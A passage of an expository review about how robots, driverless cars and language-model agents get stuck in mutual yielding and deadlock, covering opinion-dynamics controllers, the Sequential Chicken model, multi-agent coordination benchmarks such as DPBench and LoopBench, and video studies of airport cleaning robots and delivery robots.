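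Above the critical level, the robot can therefore settle on left or right but cannot stay undecided. An opinion of exactly zero would in theory stay at zero, but any noise in the sensors pushes it to one side. Mathematicians call the change at the critical level a *pitchfork bifurcation*, because a graph of the possible resting points splits there from one line into three, of which the middle one is unstable. Once the opinion is strong, the robot steers up to a set angle away from its goal. After it passes the person, its attention and opinion return to their resting levels.

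This guarantees that the robot won't remain undecided, but not how the person will respond. The proof assumes that the person keeps walking straight ahead. If Bob dodges to the side the robot has just chosen, he pushes the robot's opinion back the other way. If he also changes his mind at that moment, they block each other again, even though the robot was decisive both times.

Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 head-on trials. They gave the robot a preference for left, for right or for neither, and told the participant to bear left, bear right or walk straight on. They ran each of the nine combinations five times with a maximum steering angle of 45 degrees and five times with a maximum of 30 degrees. The participants who walked straight on represented people unaware of the robot, although they could see it.

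When the robot had no preferred side, it still always chose one, and it went left about as often as right when the participant walked straight at it. When its preference conflicted with the participant's direction, it started towards its preferred side, then switched and passed without trouble. It came closest to participants who walked straight on, because it had to avoid them without their help. The smaller angle gave shorter paths but usually less clearance, and the researchers suggest that if the angle is too small, even a decisive robot might not get out of the way.

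Participants in these trials were told where to walk and couldn't choose a side in response to the robot, so the two had little chance to get repeatedly in each other's way. The trials were also a weak test of the critical level, because the robot's attention was above it almost from the start. By the published settings, attention would pass that level when the person was about 9.4 metres away, but the two started only 6.1 metres apart. In other trials, pairs of people chose their own routes across the robot's path, and the robot got round them smoothly in the five runs the paper describes. The paper doesn't report how often anyone hesitated.

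### Whether machines should always give way

More simply, the machine can avoid competing for the same space by always letting the person go first. Stopping is usually the safest thing a slow robot can do, and delaying a robot matters less than delaying someone who has a train to catch. People also tend to like it when robots give way. Zhou (2025), in *Perceived Appropriateness*, found that when a robot behaved inappropriately in a narrow space, people strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. A review of robot navigation, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, cites a study in which participants favoured a robot that stopped to let them cross. In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, participants steered the robot themselves, and most often drove straight towards the goal and stopped if a person might run into the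 robot.

These studies covered the views of people who met the robot or steered it. They didn't include anyone waiting for the robot's delivery, or test how people would treat it after a hundred encounters.

Always giving way can also cause a deadlock. Varga, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Shared Spaces*, describe a pedestrian who stops at the kerb although they could cross. A cautious driverless car stops for them, and neither moves. In the researchers' solution, a camera system uses the person's posture, gestures and eye contact to estimate how strongly they intend to cross, on a scale from 0 to 1. While the person is near the road, the program multiplies its minimum safe distance by that number. If the estimate is 0.3, a distance of 2 metres becomes 60 centimetres. After a while, the car drives carefully past.

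This rule would end the deadlock, but it reduces the safety margin based on a guess about what the pedestrian intends. Varga and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where they generated the pedestrian's intention as a random number instead of reading it from a camera. Their program scored better than two alternatives on a combined measure of safety, speed and comfort, but they tested the program as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much the deadlock rule contributed.

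Soni and Fox argue that a driverless car should sometimes keep going, because they are concerned that pedestrians will otherwise learn to take priority over it every time.

### The Sequential Chicken model

In 2018, Fox and others proposed *Sequential Chicken*, a model in which a pedestrian and a car approach a point where their paths cross. Each path is divided into squares, and on every turn both choose at the same moment whether to go slowly, by one square, or fast, by two. They can't steer or stop, and they can signal only through their choice of speed. The model treats a collision as equivalent to each party losing a certain number of seconds. It finds a Nash equilibrium for every pair of positions by working backwards from the crossing point.

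A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the two are exactly level. If one goes slowly and the other goes fast, the slow one loses a second and the order is settled. If both do the same thing, they are still level and one turn closer to a collision. Let *T* be what it costs each of them, on average, to be still level after this turn. In equilibrium, each goes slowly with probability

(*T* − 1)/(2*T* − 1).

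With many turns left, *T* is barely more than 1 and both almost always go fast. On the last turn, *T* is the full penalty for a collision, and the probability that each goes fast approaches one half. The game is then much like the corridor, where all that matters is that the two choose differently.

| Turns left | Chance of going slowly if a collision costs 3 seconds | If it costs 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
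| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 22% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 42% |
| 4 | 4% | 48% |
| 2 | 31% | 49% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |

If they start far enough apart and a collision is as bad for each as a delay of *C* seconds, the probability that they stay level and collide is 1/(2*C* − 1). This is one in five if *C* is 3, one in 199 if *C* is 100, and about one in two million if *C* is a million. The larger *C* is, the earlier they start giving way.

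In this simplified game, the policy gives the car no overall benefit in a single encounter and leaves the pedestrian worse off. Once we count the risk of collision, each loses about a second on average. If the car had given way at once, it would still have lost about a second, but the pedestrian would have lost nothing. The policy makes more sense with a steady stream of people, where yielding to one means yielding to the next as well, or if it discourages people from stepping out.

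### The test with a real vehicle

In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported the first test of the model with people and a real driverless vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small car. For safety, the car went no faster than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. The car's program chose between full and half speed every half-second. A researcher on board could stop the car by letting go of a handle.

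The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the two were on course to meet. The further the participants got without either side giving way, the more likely they were to have slowed down, much as the model predicts. The model fit the data well between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point. Closer than that, nearly everyone slowed down, whereas the model predicts that only about half would.

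The car eventually went first in 43 per cent of these conflicts. That figure can't be used to predict how often it would go first on a street, because the experimenter started the car closer after the pedestrian won and further away after they lost, which kept the two evenly matched. The researchers also didn't compare it with a car that always yields. The test supports the model as a description of how people slow down in this setting, but it doesn't show that the policy stops people from taking priority. Testing that would require observing the same people with both kinds of car over a longer period.

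### Risk and fairness

The obvious objection to Sequential Chicken is that it relies on a threat to hit people. A mistake by a car that is deliberately holding its course could injure someone, whereas a mistake by a car that always yields will often just mean an unnecessary stop. The method also fit awkwardly with ordinary safety engineering in the experiment. The researchers had to hide pedestrians from the car's obstacle-avoidance software, which would otherwise have steered around them. They call this a severe safety risk, and relied on the hand-held cut-off to compensate for it.

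Soni and Fox reply that the risk of collision can be tiny, and that the car may not need to threaten a collision at all. People dislike vehicles coming too close, so frequent but harmless intrusions into their personal space might be enough to make them give way. The experiment offers some support for this, because the model fitted the participants' behaviour best when it treated a "collision" as only as bad as losing 3 seconds. That is far too low for being hit by a car but plausible for an uncomfortable near miss.

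The figure may also be low because participants knew someone on board would stop the car if they were in danger, so perhaps they weren't much afraid of it. The researchers had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive otherwise. This is a small piece of evidence for Fox's original point that people push harder when they know a vehicle will stop. It also means the experiment can't separate how much participants disliked a near miss from how confident they were that the car would stop.

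The model's equilibrium may also be unfair to pedestrians. A car is stronger and has less to lose, so in equilibrium it is less likely to yield, while the pedestrian yields as often as before. The car therefore wins more often. People who walk slowly or can't see the car's changes of speed would be at a further disadvantage, since the model allows no other signal.

One reply is that the penalty for a collision is a setting in the car's program. In the experiment, the program used the same penalty for both parties, 100 seconds, so the car behaved as if it had as much to lose as the pedestrian. A regulator could require a higher penalty for the car, which would make it yield more often, or require it always to yield to anyone who seems unable to respond. The second rule would require the car to recognise those people reliably, and anyone who could pass for one of them would get priority every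 time.

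## Tests with machines on both sides

With machines on both sides, researchers can program the whole encounter, change one rule at a time and run it again hundreds of times.

### Two robots that each simulate the other

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, builds robots that simulate their possible next actions before choosing one. A program he calls a consequence engine predicts the paths and any collisions that would result from each action. In almost all his earlier experiments, only one robot had such an engine. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) describes a test in which his group gave one to each of two simulated robots and sent them towards each other like pedestrians on a pavement.

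The robots usually passed each other without trouble, but in 10 to 20 percent of trials they fell into a dance. In one trial, the impasse lasted until each robot had turned five times, and Winfield's group hadn't yet worked out what ended it. Winfield thought random differences in the robots' starting directions almost certainly explained why only some trials produced a dance. That is plausible, because a robot already angled to one side may be more likely to pass on that side.

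Winfield's article doesn't explain how each engine predicted the other robot's movements, which we would need to know to explain the dance. The simplest engine would predict that the other robot keeps to its present course. Both robots would then be of order 1, and each would step aside to let the other go straight on. A more elaborate engine could also simulate the other robot's engine, but two robots with the same program would still be of the same order, which makes it hard for them to get past each other.

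### Teaching robots which side to take

In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025) had robots learn which side to pass on. They describe a pass by its *winding number*. The direction from one robot to the other turns as they pass, and the winding number is that turn as a fraction of a full circle, positive if anticlockwise. A complete head-on pass is half a turn, so its winding number is +½ if both robots keep right and −½ if both keep left.

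The number is useful because the direction from Alice to Bob always turns by the same amount as the direction from Bob to Alice. If both aim for a positive number, or both for a negative one, they choose compatible sides. An earlier method rewarded robots for making the number large, whether positive or negative. Nakao and colleagues point out that this makes both sides equally attractive, so robots in a symmetrical encounter keep switching between them.

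In this method, a neural network chooses a signed target for each of the other robots, along with a weight for how much that robot currently matters. A conventional planner then looks for movements that approach the goal, keep clear of the other robots and come close to the targets. The network learned by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. Every robot runs a copy of the same network, but the copies update their targets at staggered times, which may itself help to keep the robots from changing course simultaneously.

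The researchers tested groups of robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. In one simulated run with nine robots, those using ORCA, the standard reciprocal method, gave way to each other and stopped. In another run with seven, five of the robots using the earlier winding-number method wavered on the spot, unable to settle on a side. That group finished in 9.9 units of time, compared with 7.4 for the group with learned targets.

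Seven real tabletop robots, each 3 centimetres across, then made 200 such crossings with each of three methods. Significantly more runs succeeded with the learned targets than with either the earlier winding-number method or a planner that ignored winding numbers. In another 200 runs per method with randomly placed goals, the differences were not significant. That would be expected if the benefit comes from breaking symmetry, since random goals rarely produce a symmetrical encounter. All the robots in a run used the same method, so the trials don't show how well the learned habit would work with a person or robot that had a different one.

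### Making joint hesitation unstable

Robots on crossing paths also have to settle which goes first. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) lists mutual yielding as one form of deadlock. Its solution belongs to the same family as the opinion dynamics of Cathcart and colleagues, but the robots keep to their planned paths and change only their speed.

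Each robot has a decision value *z*, which is positive when it speeds up and negative when it slows down. The program estimates from everyone's movements who will reach the contested spot first, and this pushes *z* up for the robot that is ahead and down for the one behind. We can see how this prevents mutual yielding in a simplified version with two robots, A and B, that are due to arrive together. For small values of *z*,

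τ*ż*<sub>A</sub> = −ρ*z*<sub>A</sub> + *c*(*z*<sub>A</sub> − *z*<sub>B</sub>),

and the equation for B is the same with the letters swapped. Here τ sets the pace of change, ρ sets how quickly a decision fades, and *c* is larger when the conflict is more urgent. Adding the two equations shows what happens to a change of speed that the robots share, and subtracting them shows what happens to a difference between them:

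τ d(*z*<sub>A</sub> + *z*<sub>B</sub>)/d*t* = −ρ(*z*<sub>A</sub> + *z*<sub>B</sub>)

τ d(*z*<sub>A</sub> − *z*<sub>B</sub>)/d*t* = (2*c* − ρ)(*z*<sub>A</sub> − *z*<sub>B</sub>)

If both robots slow down equally, neither gains a lead, so nothing sustains the slowdown and it fades. If one slows down slightly more, the difference grows if 2*c* exceeds ρ. A tiny lead turns into a settled order faster when the conflict is more urgent.

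Sinhmar and colleagues simulated their method on 50 layouts for each of five group sizes, from 4 to 32 robots. In all 250 runs, every robot reached its goal and kept a safe distance. ORCA, LIVEPOINT and two controllers based on safety rules all did worse on the same layouts. The team then tried the method on six small wheeled robots that met in the middle of a room. Each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 centimetres between two trials, yet one robot went first in one trial and last in the other. The method doesn't require anyone to assign priorities, but a bystander would have had little chance of predicting which robot would go first.

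The researchers prove that the method avoids collisions, deadlock and livelock, but only if every robot uses it. The proof also doesn't cover head-on meetings, because two robots on the same line can't get past each other by changing speed. The robots in the corridor would still need a separate program to find a new path.

### A convention that nobody programmed

Robots that train together can develop a convention by themselves. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to reach their own goals using only a forward-facing depth camera. Dozens practised at a time in the same simulated spaces. Nothing in the training objective encouraged them to follow each other or coordinate their turns.

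But when two groups met head-on, the robots consistently gave way to the right, including those at the back. They also learned to pause before reaching a contested gap, in open space where they were less likely to block anyone. The same program then controlled six real robots without further training, and they crossed a narrow bridge from opposite ends in two teams of three.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced yielding to the right because it reduced collisions and helped the robots make progress. They didn't test this explanation or count how often the robots yielded. Nothing in their description obviously favours right over left, so another round of training might produce robots that yield to the left. Each group would do well by itself, but robots from the two groups would block each other.

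Practising with other robots seems to have been essential. Robots trained alone could avoid obstacles, but when the researchers put many of them together, fewer finished and more fell over. Even among robots that had trained together, in a maze with 256 or more of them, a few backed away suddenly when another robot came into view, which led to collisions and falls.

### Language models that reason about each other

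In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action. Mu and colleagues built such agents with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gave each a fixed order of theory of mind, and paired them in four tasks. In the two-option game, the agents had to choose different options from each other in each of 15 rounds and could earn up to 75 points. In two grid puzzles, they had to reach their own goals without blocking each other, and in the narrower one, an agent had to step away from its goal to let the other through. In the last task, they cooked and delivered onion soup in a small, symmetrical kitchen.

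"Matched" in the table means the orders differ by one. The ranges cover the averages of the different pairs, and a failed attempt counts as the maximum number of steps.

| Task | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option game, seeing only the previous round | 75 points | 0 points |
| Wider grid, at most 30 steps | 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
| Narrower grid, at most 30 steps | 7 to 8 steps | 30 steps |
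| Kitchen, at most 100 steps | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

In another version of the game, the agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option so far. Most mismatched pairs then averaged between 12 and 22 points. The two agents usually switched options at the same time, so the counts for the two options became nearly equal and gave no clear guidance. Randomness in the model's output occasionally made their choices differ. Two agents of order 1 still scored nothing.

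Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 and uses each simulation to predict the real partner's next action. It counts each simulation's errors and chooses the action that fits the prediction of the one with the fewest. With partners of a fixed order, it scored 70 or 75 points in the two-option game, so it lost at most one round.

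Two of these adaptive agents scored 0 together. After a clash, both agents first trust the imaginary partner of order 0, which predicts a switch, so both stay. The partner of order 1 had correctly predicted that the other agent would stay, so next time both agents trust that prediction and switch. Each of the three imaginary partners has now made one mistake, so both agents go back to trusting the partner of order 0, and the cycle repeats. Both agents keep revising their view of the other, but they make the same revision at the same time, like the identical learners in the corridor.

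A randomized version avoids this. Each mistake cuts an imaginary partner's weight to about 37 per cent of its previous value, and the agent picks one of the three at random, in proportion to their weights. Two such agents averaged 68 points together, though randomizing lowered the score by a few points with most partners of a fixed order.

Matching the orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues repeated the game with three options, so that any choice by the partner had two good responses, and made the model's output more random. Mismatched pairs then averaged between 35 and 66 points, and one matched combination fell to 47. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

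### Predicting a partner or dividing the work

In *Theory of Scene* (September 2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested a way to coordinate without predicting the partner. In one task, two copies of the model Qwen3.5 had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. They chose at the same time and couldn't exchange messages. Some balls needed both agents at once, but if both chose any other ball, neither got it. Two similar tasks involved surveying areas and searching rooms. The table gives the percentage of successful runs across all three tasks.

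| What the prompt asked each agent to do | Targets to split | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Reject arbitrary choices | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Work out a division of labour | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Labeling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough to coordinate them. With randomness turned off, agents told only to take the most useful action never completed the ball task when they had to split the balls. They chose the same ball, collided, made the same switch and collided again.

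Agents predicted their partner's target correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when both had to choose the same one, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to choose different ones, which is when they most needed accurate predictions. A model tends to predict a copy of itself by repeating its own reasoning, but the copy is likely to act on the same prediction and change its choice.

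Adding randomness also has limits. Two agents that choose from eight balls with the same probabilities will pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. Each success removes two balls, so the best possible chance falls to 5/6, then 3/4, then 1/2. The chance of clearing the table in four steps without a collision is therefore at most 27 per cent. Ten steps allow for some collisions, but each collision uses up a step.

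The prompt that worked best asked each agent whether the scene had already divided the work, and whether each target required the agents to act together, separately or in turn. The agent then derived a plan for the whole team and did the part its role indicated. The Leader and Follower labels become useful once both agents share a list. For example, if both list the balls from left to right, the Leader can take the first and the Follower the second.

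Yuan and colleagues then gave this analysis to agents that still acted by predicting their partner. Their success rate rose from 73 to 89 per cent when they had to split the targets, but fell from 87 to 69 per cent when they had to take them together. The agents could agree on a plan and still depart from it because their predictions differed. The new prompt had a smaller advantage in an established cooking game. Teams using it delivered 1.67 times as many dishes as teams using the simplest method, while teams that predicted each other delivered 1.41 times as many.

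### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set out in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a second fork that a neighbour won't release.

Each philosopher was a copy of the same language model. At every step, it could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. A run counted as a deadlock if at any point all five forks were held and nobody could eat, or if the group failed to finish its meals within 30 steps. The researchers compared the models with players that acted at random, both when everyone moved at once and when they took turns.

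| Player | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate when everyone moved at once could be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. Groups that deadlocked less often didn't always eat more. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 deadlocked more often than the random players but ate about 50 per cent more meals per step.

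Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to reduce the 90 per cent rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with everyone moving at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt that leaves out the goal | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt to think about what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
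| Prompt to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

The agents all write their messages at the same time, so after one round they know each other's plans but have no chance to agree on new ones. With three rounds, some can change their plans and the others can take that into account before anyone acts. Letting the agents remember the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

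The fixed rule produced the most meals. Even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so they can't all end up holding the fork on the same side. The advice to wait sometimes also prevented deadlock, but it produced fewer than half as many meals as the fixed rule.

The prompt about neighbours may have worked because it also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to take a fork at once, and not because the agents predicted each other well. Its success therefore may not contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that prediction often failed.

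### Grabbing and waiting

The standard deadlock in this game occurs because everyone reaches for a fork and nobody gives way. It meets Coffman's conditions, since each philosopher keeps a fork while waiting for another and the waiting forms a circle. If one philosopher put down a fork, a neighbour could eat, so this deadlock is not a failure of mutual yielding.

When Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 took turns, they mostly got stuck in a different way, alternating between waiting and failed attempts to take a fork until time ran out. In runs where Claude deadlocked, about 36 per cent of its actions were waits, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini in runs without deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this pattern to a tendency to wait by default.

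Some of these standoffs may be mutual-yielding failures, in which two agents each hold back to leave room for the other. The record of actions isn't enough to confirm this, because an agent may also wait out of indecision. No agent put down a fork in these runs either, so an agent that already had one kept blocking a neighbour while it waited.

Taking turns normally breaks the symmetry, because the second agent can see what the first has done, but it doesn't help if the first has done nothing. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about as often when they took turns as when they acted at the same time.

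### Deferring in conversation

Chat agents could get stuck in the same way. Suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. One writes that any day works and asks the other to choose, and the other replies that it is happy to fit in and asks the first to decide. They take turns, so timing is not the problem, but each hands the decision back. If both keep doing this, they are in a livelock, exchanging messages without ever setting a date.

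The fork and ball tests are only indirect evidence about such conversations. The closest result comes from agents prompted to reject any choice that rested on an arbitrary convention. Yuan and colleagues report that these agents failed to commit, and that about a third of their steps achieved nothing when they had to split the targets. Choosing Tuesday over an equally good Wednesday is also arbitrary, so an assistant that required a good reason for every choice could not propose either day.

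One assistant can end the exchange by proposing a date. Both could also follow a rule that whichever one receives an open question must answer with a specific proposal. Telling both to be more assertive would be riskier, because they could insist on different days and remain deadlocked.

### Learning over repeated rounds

Many tests of repeated coordination use the battle of the sexes, a game in which Alice prefers a concert and Bob prefers a film, but both would rather go out together than separately. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models cooperated in some repeated games but did poorly in this one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Akata and colleagues in which a prompting method called SCoT significantly improved coordination. The method also made people more likely to think they were playing with another person.

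In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models coordinated better as the rounds went on. By the end, pairs of Claude 3.5 agents chose the same outing almost every time, GPT-4o pairs coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated. A pair can fail to coordinate because both agents insist on their own preference or because both yield, so these scores measure overall coordination, not mutual yielding specifically.

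### Whether the protocol matters more than the model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines whether agents coordinate or deadlock. They use "protocol" to mean the rules around the model, such as who moves when, what messages the agents can exchange and what the prompt tells them. Their best evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 90 per cent deadlock to none without any change to the model. Yuan and colleagues' results also support this, since a different prompt raised the same model's success from about 71 to nearly 100 per cent.

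But Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the new prompts and the longer discussions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve. Under the original protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The most successful prompts also gave the agents a solution, so the results show that the model can follow a good rule but not that it could have found one.

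*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a rule themselves. It arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. If all of them start with the same colour and all switch, they clash again, as in the corridor. Because the number of agents is odd, they can't get below one clash between neighbours.

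OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved between 58 and 73 per cent of the possible improvement, averaged over each run. GPT-4.1 Nano achieved less than 5 per cent, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also stayed stuck. All five models used the same protocol, so the difference came from the models. The notes o3 kept for itself show that it escaped by deciding, after several rounds of switching in step with its neighbours, to wait a turn before changing colour. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest number should switch while the others stayed.

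The weaker models could use such ideas even though they hadn't found them. When the researchers gave o3's notes to o3-mini, it escaped in two out of three trials. Reasoning wasn't necessary. A simple program that updated each colour with a probability of 0.3 got closer to the best result than o3 did, but was less steady once it got there.

Newer models have since replaced those in DPBench. The more recent *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of thirteen models with a copy of itself for single rounds without messages, and told each copy that its partner was the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best joint result, with 0 for what players get in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. In games where the two had to choose differently, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several open-weight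 models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, but all of them were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

GPT-5.6 Luna's score is surprising because two copies with exactly the same information can't reliably choose differently, however capable they are. Some difference between the copies must have affected their choices. The researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which may have been enough, although they also say the copies had no player number that could break the tie.

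A model's ability therefore matters most when there is a difference the agents could use but nobody has told them how to use it. If the prompt gives a clear rule, even a fairly weak model can follow it. Such a rule is easy to set when one company runs all the agents. But assistants from two companies may follow different rules, or both be numbered 1.

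## Observations of robots and driverless cars in public

Robots and driverless cars also encounter people and each other outside experiments. Researchers often study video of these encounters.

### Going through an encounter moment by moment

Much of this research borrows its method from sociologists who study conversation. They transcribe pauses and overlaps as well as words, because a "yes" after a second's silence can mean something different from an immediate one. Timing matters in movement too. If Bob steps aside before Alice moves, he is making an offer, but if he takes the same step just after she moves, he is reacting to her.

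In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) applied the method to two cleaning robots at a large European airport, one chest-high and one hip-high. They recorded six hours of video, mostly with hand-held cameras, and picked out 40 fragments in which something went wrong, went especially smoothly, or seemed typical or unusual. They discussed every fragment as a group, then transcribed the order of events in 22 clips of up to a minute each.

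The clips can show how one encounter unfolded in more detail than a bystander would notice. They can't show how often the robots failed, because the researchers chose clips that would be useful to designers and weren't trying to evaluate the robots. For much of the time, the robots moved around without trouble.

### The halting problem

In 2023, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen used the term *halting problem* for situations where a driverless car stops and the people around it can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck. The name comes from an unrelated problem in computer science, about whether a program will ever finish running. Companies keep most of their driving data secret, so the researchers used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while testing the cars.

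The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) gives the example of a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slows down as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. The family then begins to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat winds down the window and apologises for the car.

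For those 11 seconds, the car and the family each seemed to be waiting for the other, like two people at a doorway, and then both went at once. A wave would probably have shown a human driver who should go first, but it had no visible effect on the car. The car may have been programmed to wait until the family seemed likely to stay where they were, rather than to give way to them. If so, it started moving because they were standing still, just as they gave up waiting for it.

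Driverless cars also have trouble at American four-way stops, where every driver must stop and whoever arrived first normally goes first. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that driverless cars stop there and take a very long time to decide whether to go. They sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, then stop again. Brown's earlier essay, *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), mentions a car that halted at a four-way stop just because another driver was slow to enter the junction.

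A driverless car's long pause is misleading because drivers use timing to judge what others intend. Suppose Alice thinks a stopped car is equally likely to be giving way or about to go. After three seconds, a car that is giving way will still be there, but a human driver who was about to go has only a one in five chance of still being there. If the car hasn't moved by then, Alice should put the chance that it is giving way at 83 per cent. But if a driverless car that was about to go has a three in five chance of still being there, she should put it at only 63 per cent. If she judges the driverless car by human timing and sets off, the risk that it is also about to go is more than twice what she thinks. These numbers are invented, but slow decisions can cause conflicts in this way as well as delays.

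### An encounter in an airport hall

Brown and colleagues found a similar sequence at the airport. A couple and a mother with her child were walking separately across a hall when they reached one of the cleaning robots at about the same time.

1. The robot was moving across their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived.
2. It stopped directly in front of them, and both groups stopped too.
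3. For a few seconds, nobody moved, and the robot showed no sign of setting off.
4. The passengers started to walk round it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other.
5. Almost immediately, the robot started moving too, into the new path of the mother and child.
6. The mother pulled her child along, almost at a run, to get past in time. The robot turned slightly towards them as they went.

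Brown and colleagues conclude that the robot had not stopped to let anyone pass. If so, only the passengers were giving way, and they mistook its halt for an offer to let them pass. However, if the robot stopped because its program predicted a collision, it was accommodating them too. The video can't show why the robot stopped. The remedy depends on the reason, because a robot that was yielding should have kept still until everyone had passed, while one that misjudged the risk of a collision should not have stopped at all.

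In another clip, people made room for the robot, but it didn't use the space. Three people were queuing at a café when the robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. After a second or two, the second person widened the gap further. The robot turned its steering wheel fully one way and then the other, and finally went round the end of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

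Trautman's freezing robot stops because its program doesn't predict that people will make room, but here people had already made room twice. A robot therefore needs to recognise cooperation when it happens as well as predict it. Hannah Pelikan, one of the airport researchers, argues in the Stockholm University article that a machine should accelerate quickly when people make space for it. That would have helped at the café, but it would be risky if the gap had opened for another reason, such as the man stepping forward to order.

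The delays at the airport were short, the robots mostly avoided collisions, and the cleaning staff said the robots saved time. But the cleaners had to supervise the robots. When passengers came off a plane and surrounded one at the gate, a supervisor had to drive it away. Brown and colleagues are more concerned about what will happen when such robots are common and the small delays add up.

### Counting encounters on the pavement

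Delivery robots could provide better statistics, since they travel the same pavements every day. According to *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers have studied them through online surveys, YouTube videos and experiments, and field studies have often been limited to short routes chosen in advance. Commercial robots increasingly operate outside researchers' control. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) used video analysis to study how bystanders deal with the robots, which gives detail about individual meetings but not how often they happen.

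Fixed cameras are better suited to counting. NAU's *Got robot delivery?* describes a study at Northern Arizona University, where delivery robots have shared the campus paths since 2019. Researchers filmed 10 sites for a week and classified interactions as dangerous, moderate or not a conflict. For each conflict, they recorded whether the person or the robot entered the contested space first, and who did what to avoid a collision. The order of entry can show who cut in front of whom, but it is less useful for studying deadlock, because neither enters first if both stop short of the contested space.

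*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study with a robot that ran into difficulties, recorded 29 occasions in 15.5 hours when passers-by stepped in to help. Researchers were controlling the robot, so the figure doesn't show how often an autonomous robot gets stuck. Help from passers-by could end a standoff before anyone reports it.

Collections of online videos have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to post a strange encounter than an uneventful one. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments on them, and concluded that robots need better ways to negotiate a path with several people at once and to ask for help. The videos are good evidence that these problems exist, but we can't tell how common they are without knowing how many encounters nobody posted.

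Recent pavement trials also suggest how a robot could learn to hesitate. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human operators drove 281 robots by remote control along pavements in several cities, producing 300 hours of training data. In the same situation, one operator may reasonably wait for a pedestrian while another goes first. A program that averages these examples could creep forward without signalling either choice. One that chooses afresh at every moment could start to go and then stop. He and colleagues warn that existing methods can smooth out such differences or produce movements that are inconsistent over time. Their own method scores a set of typical movements and then refines them into a path.

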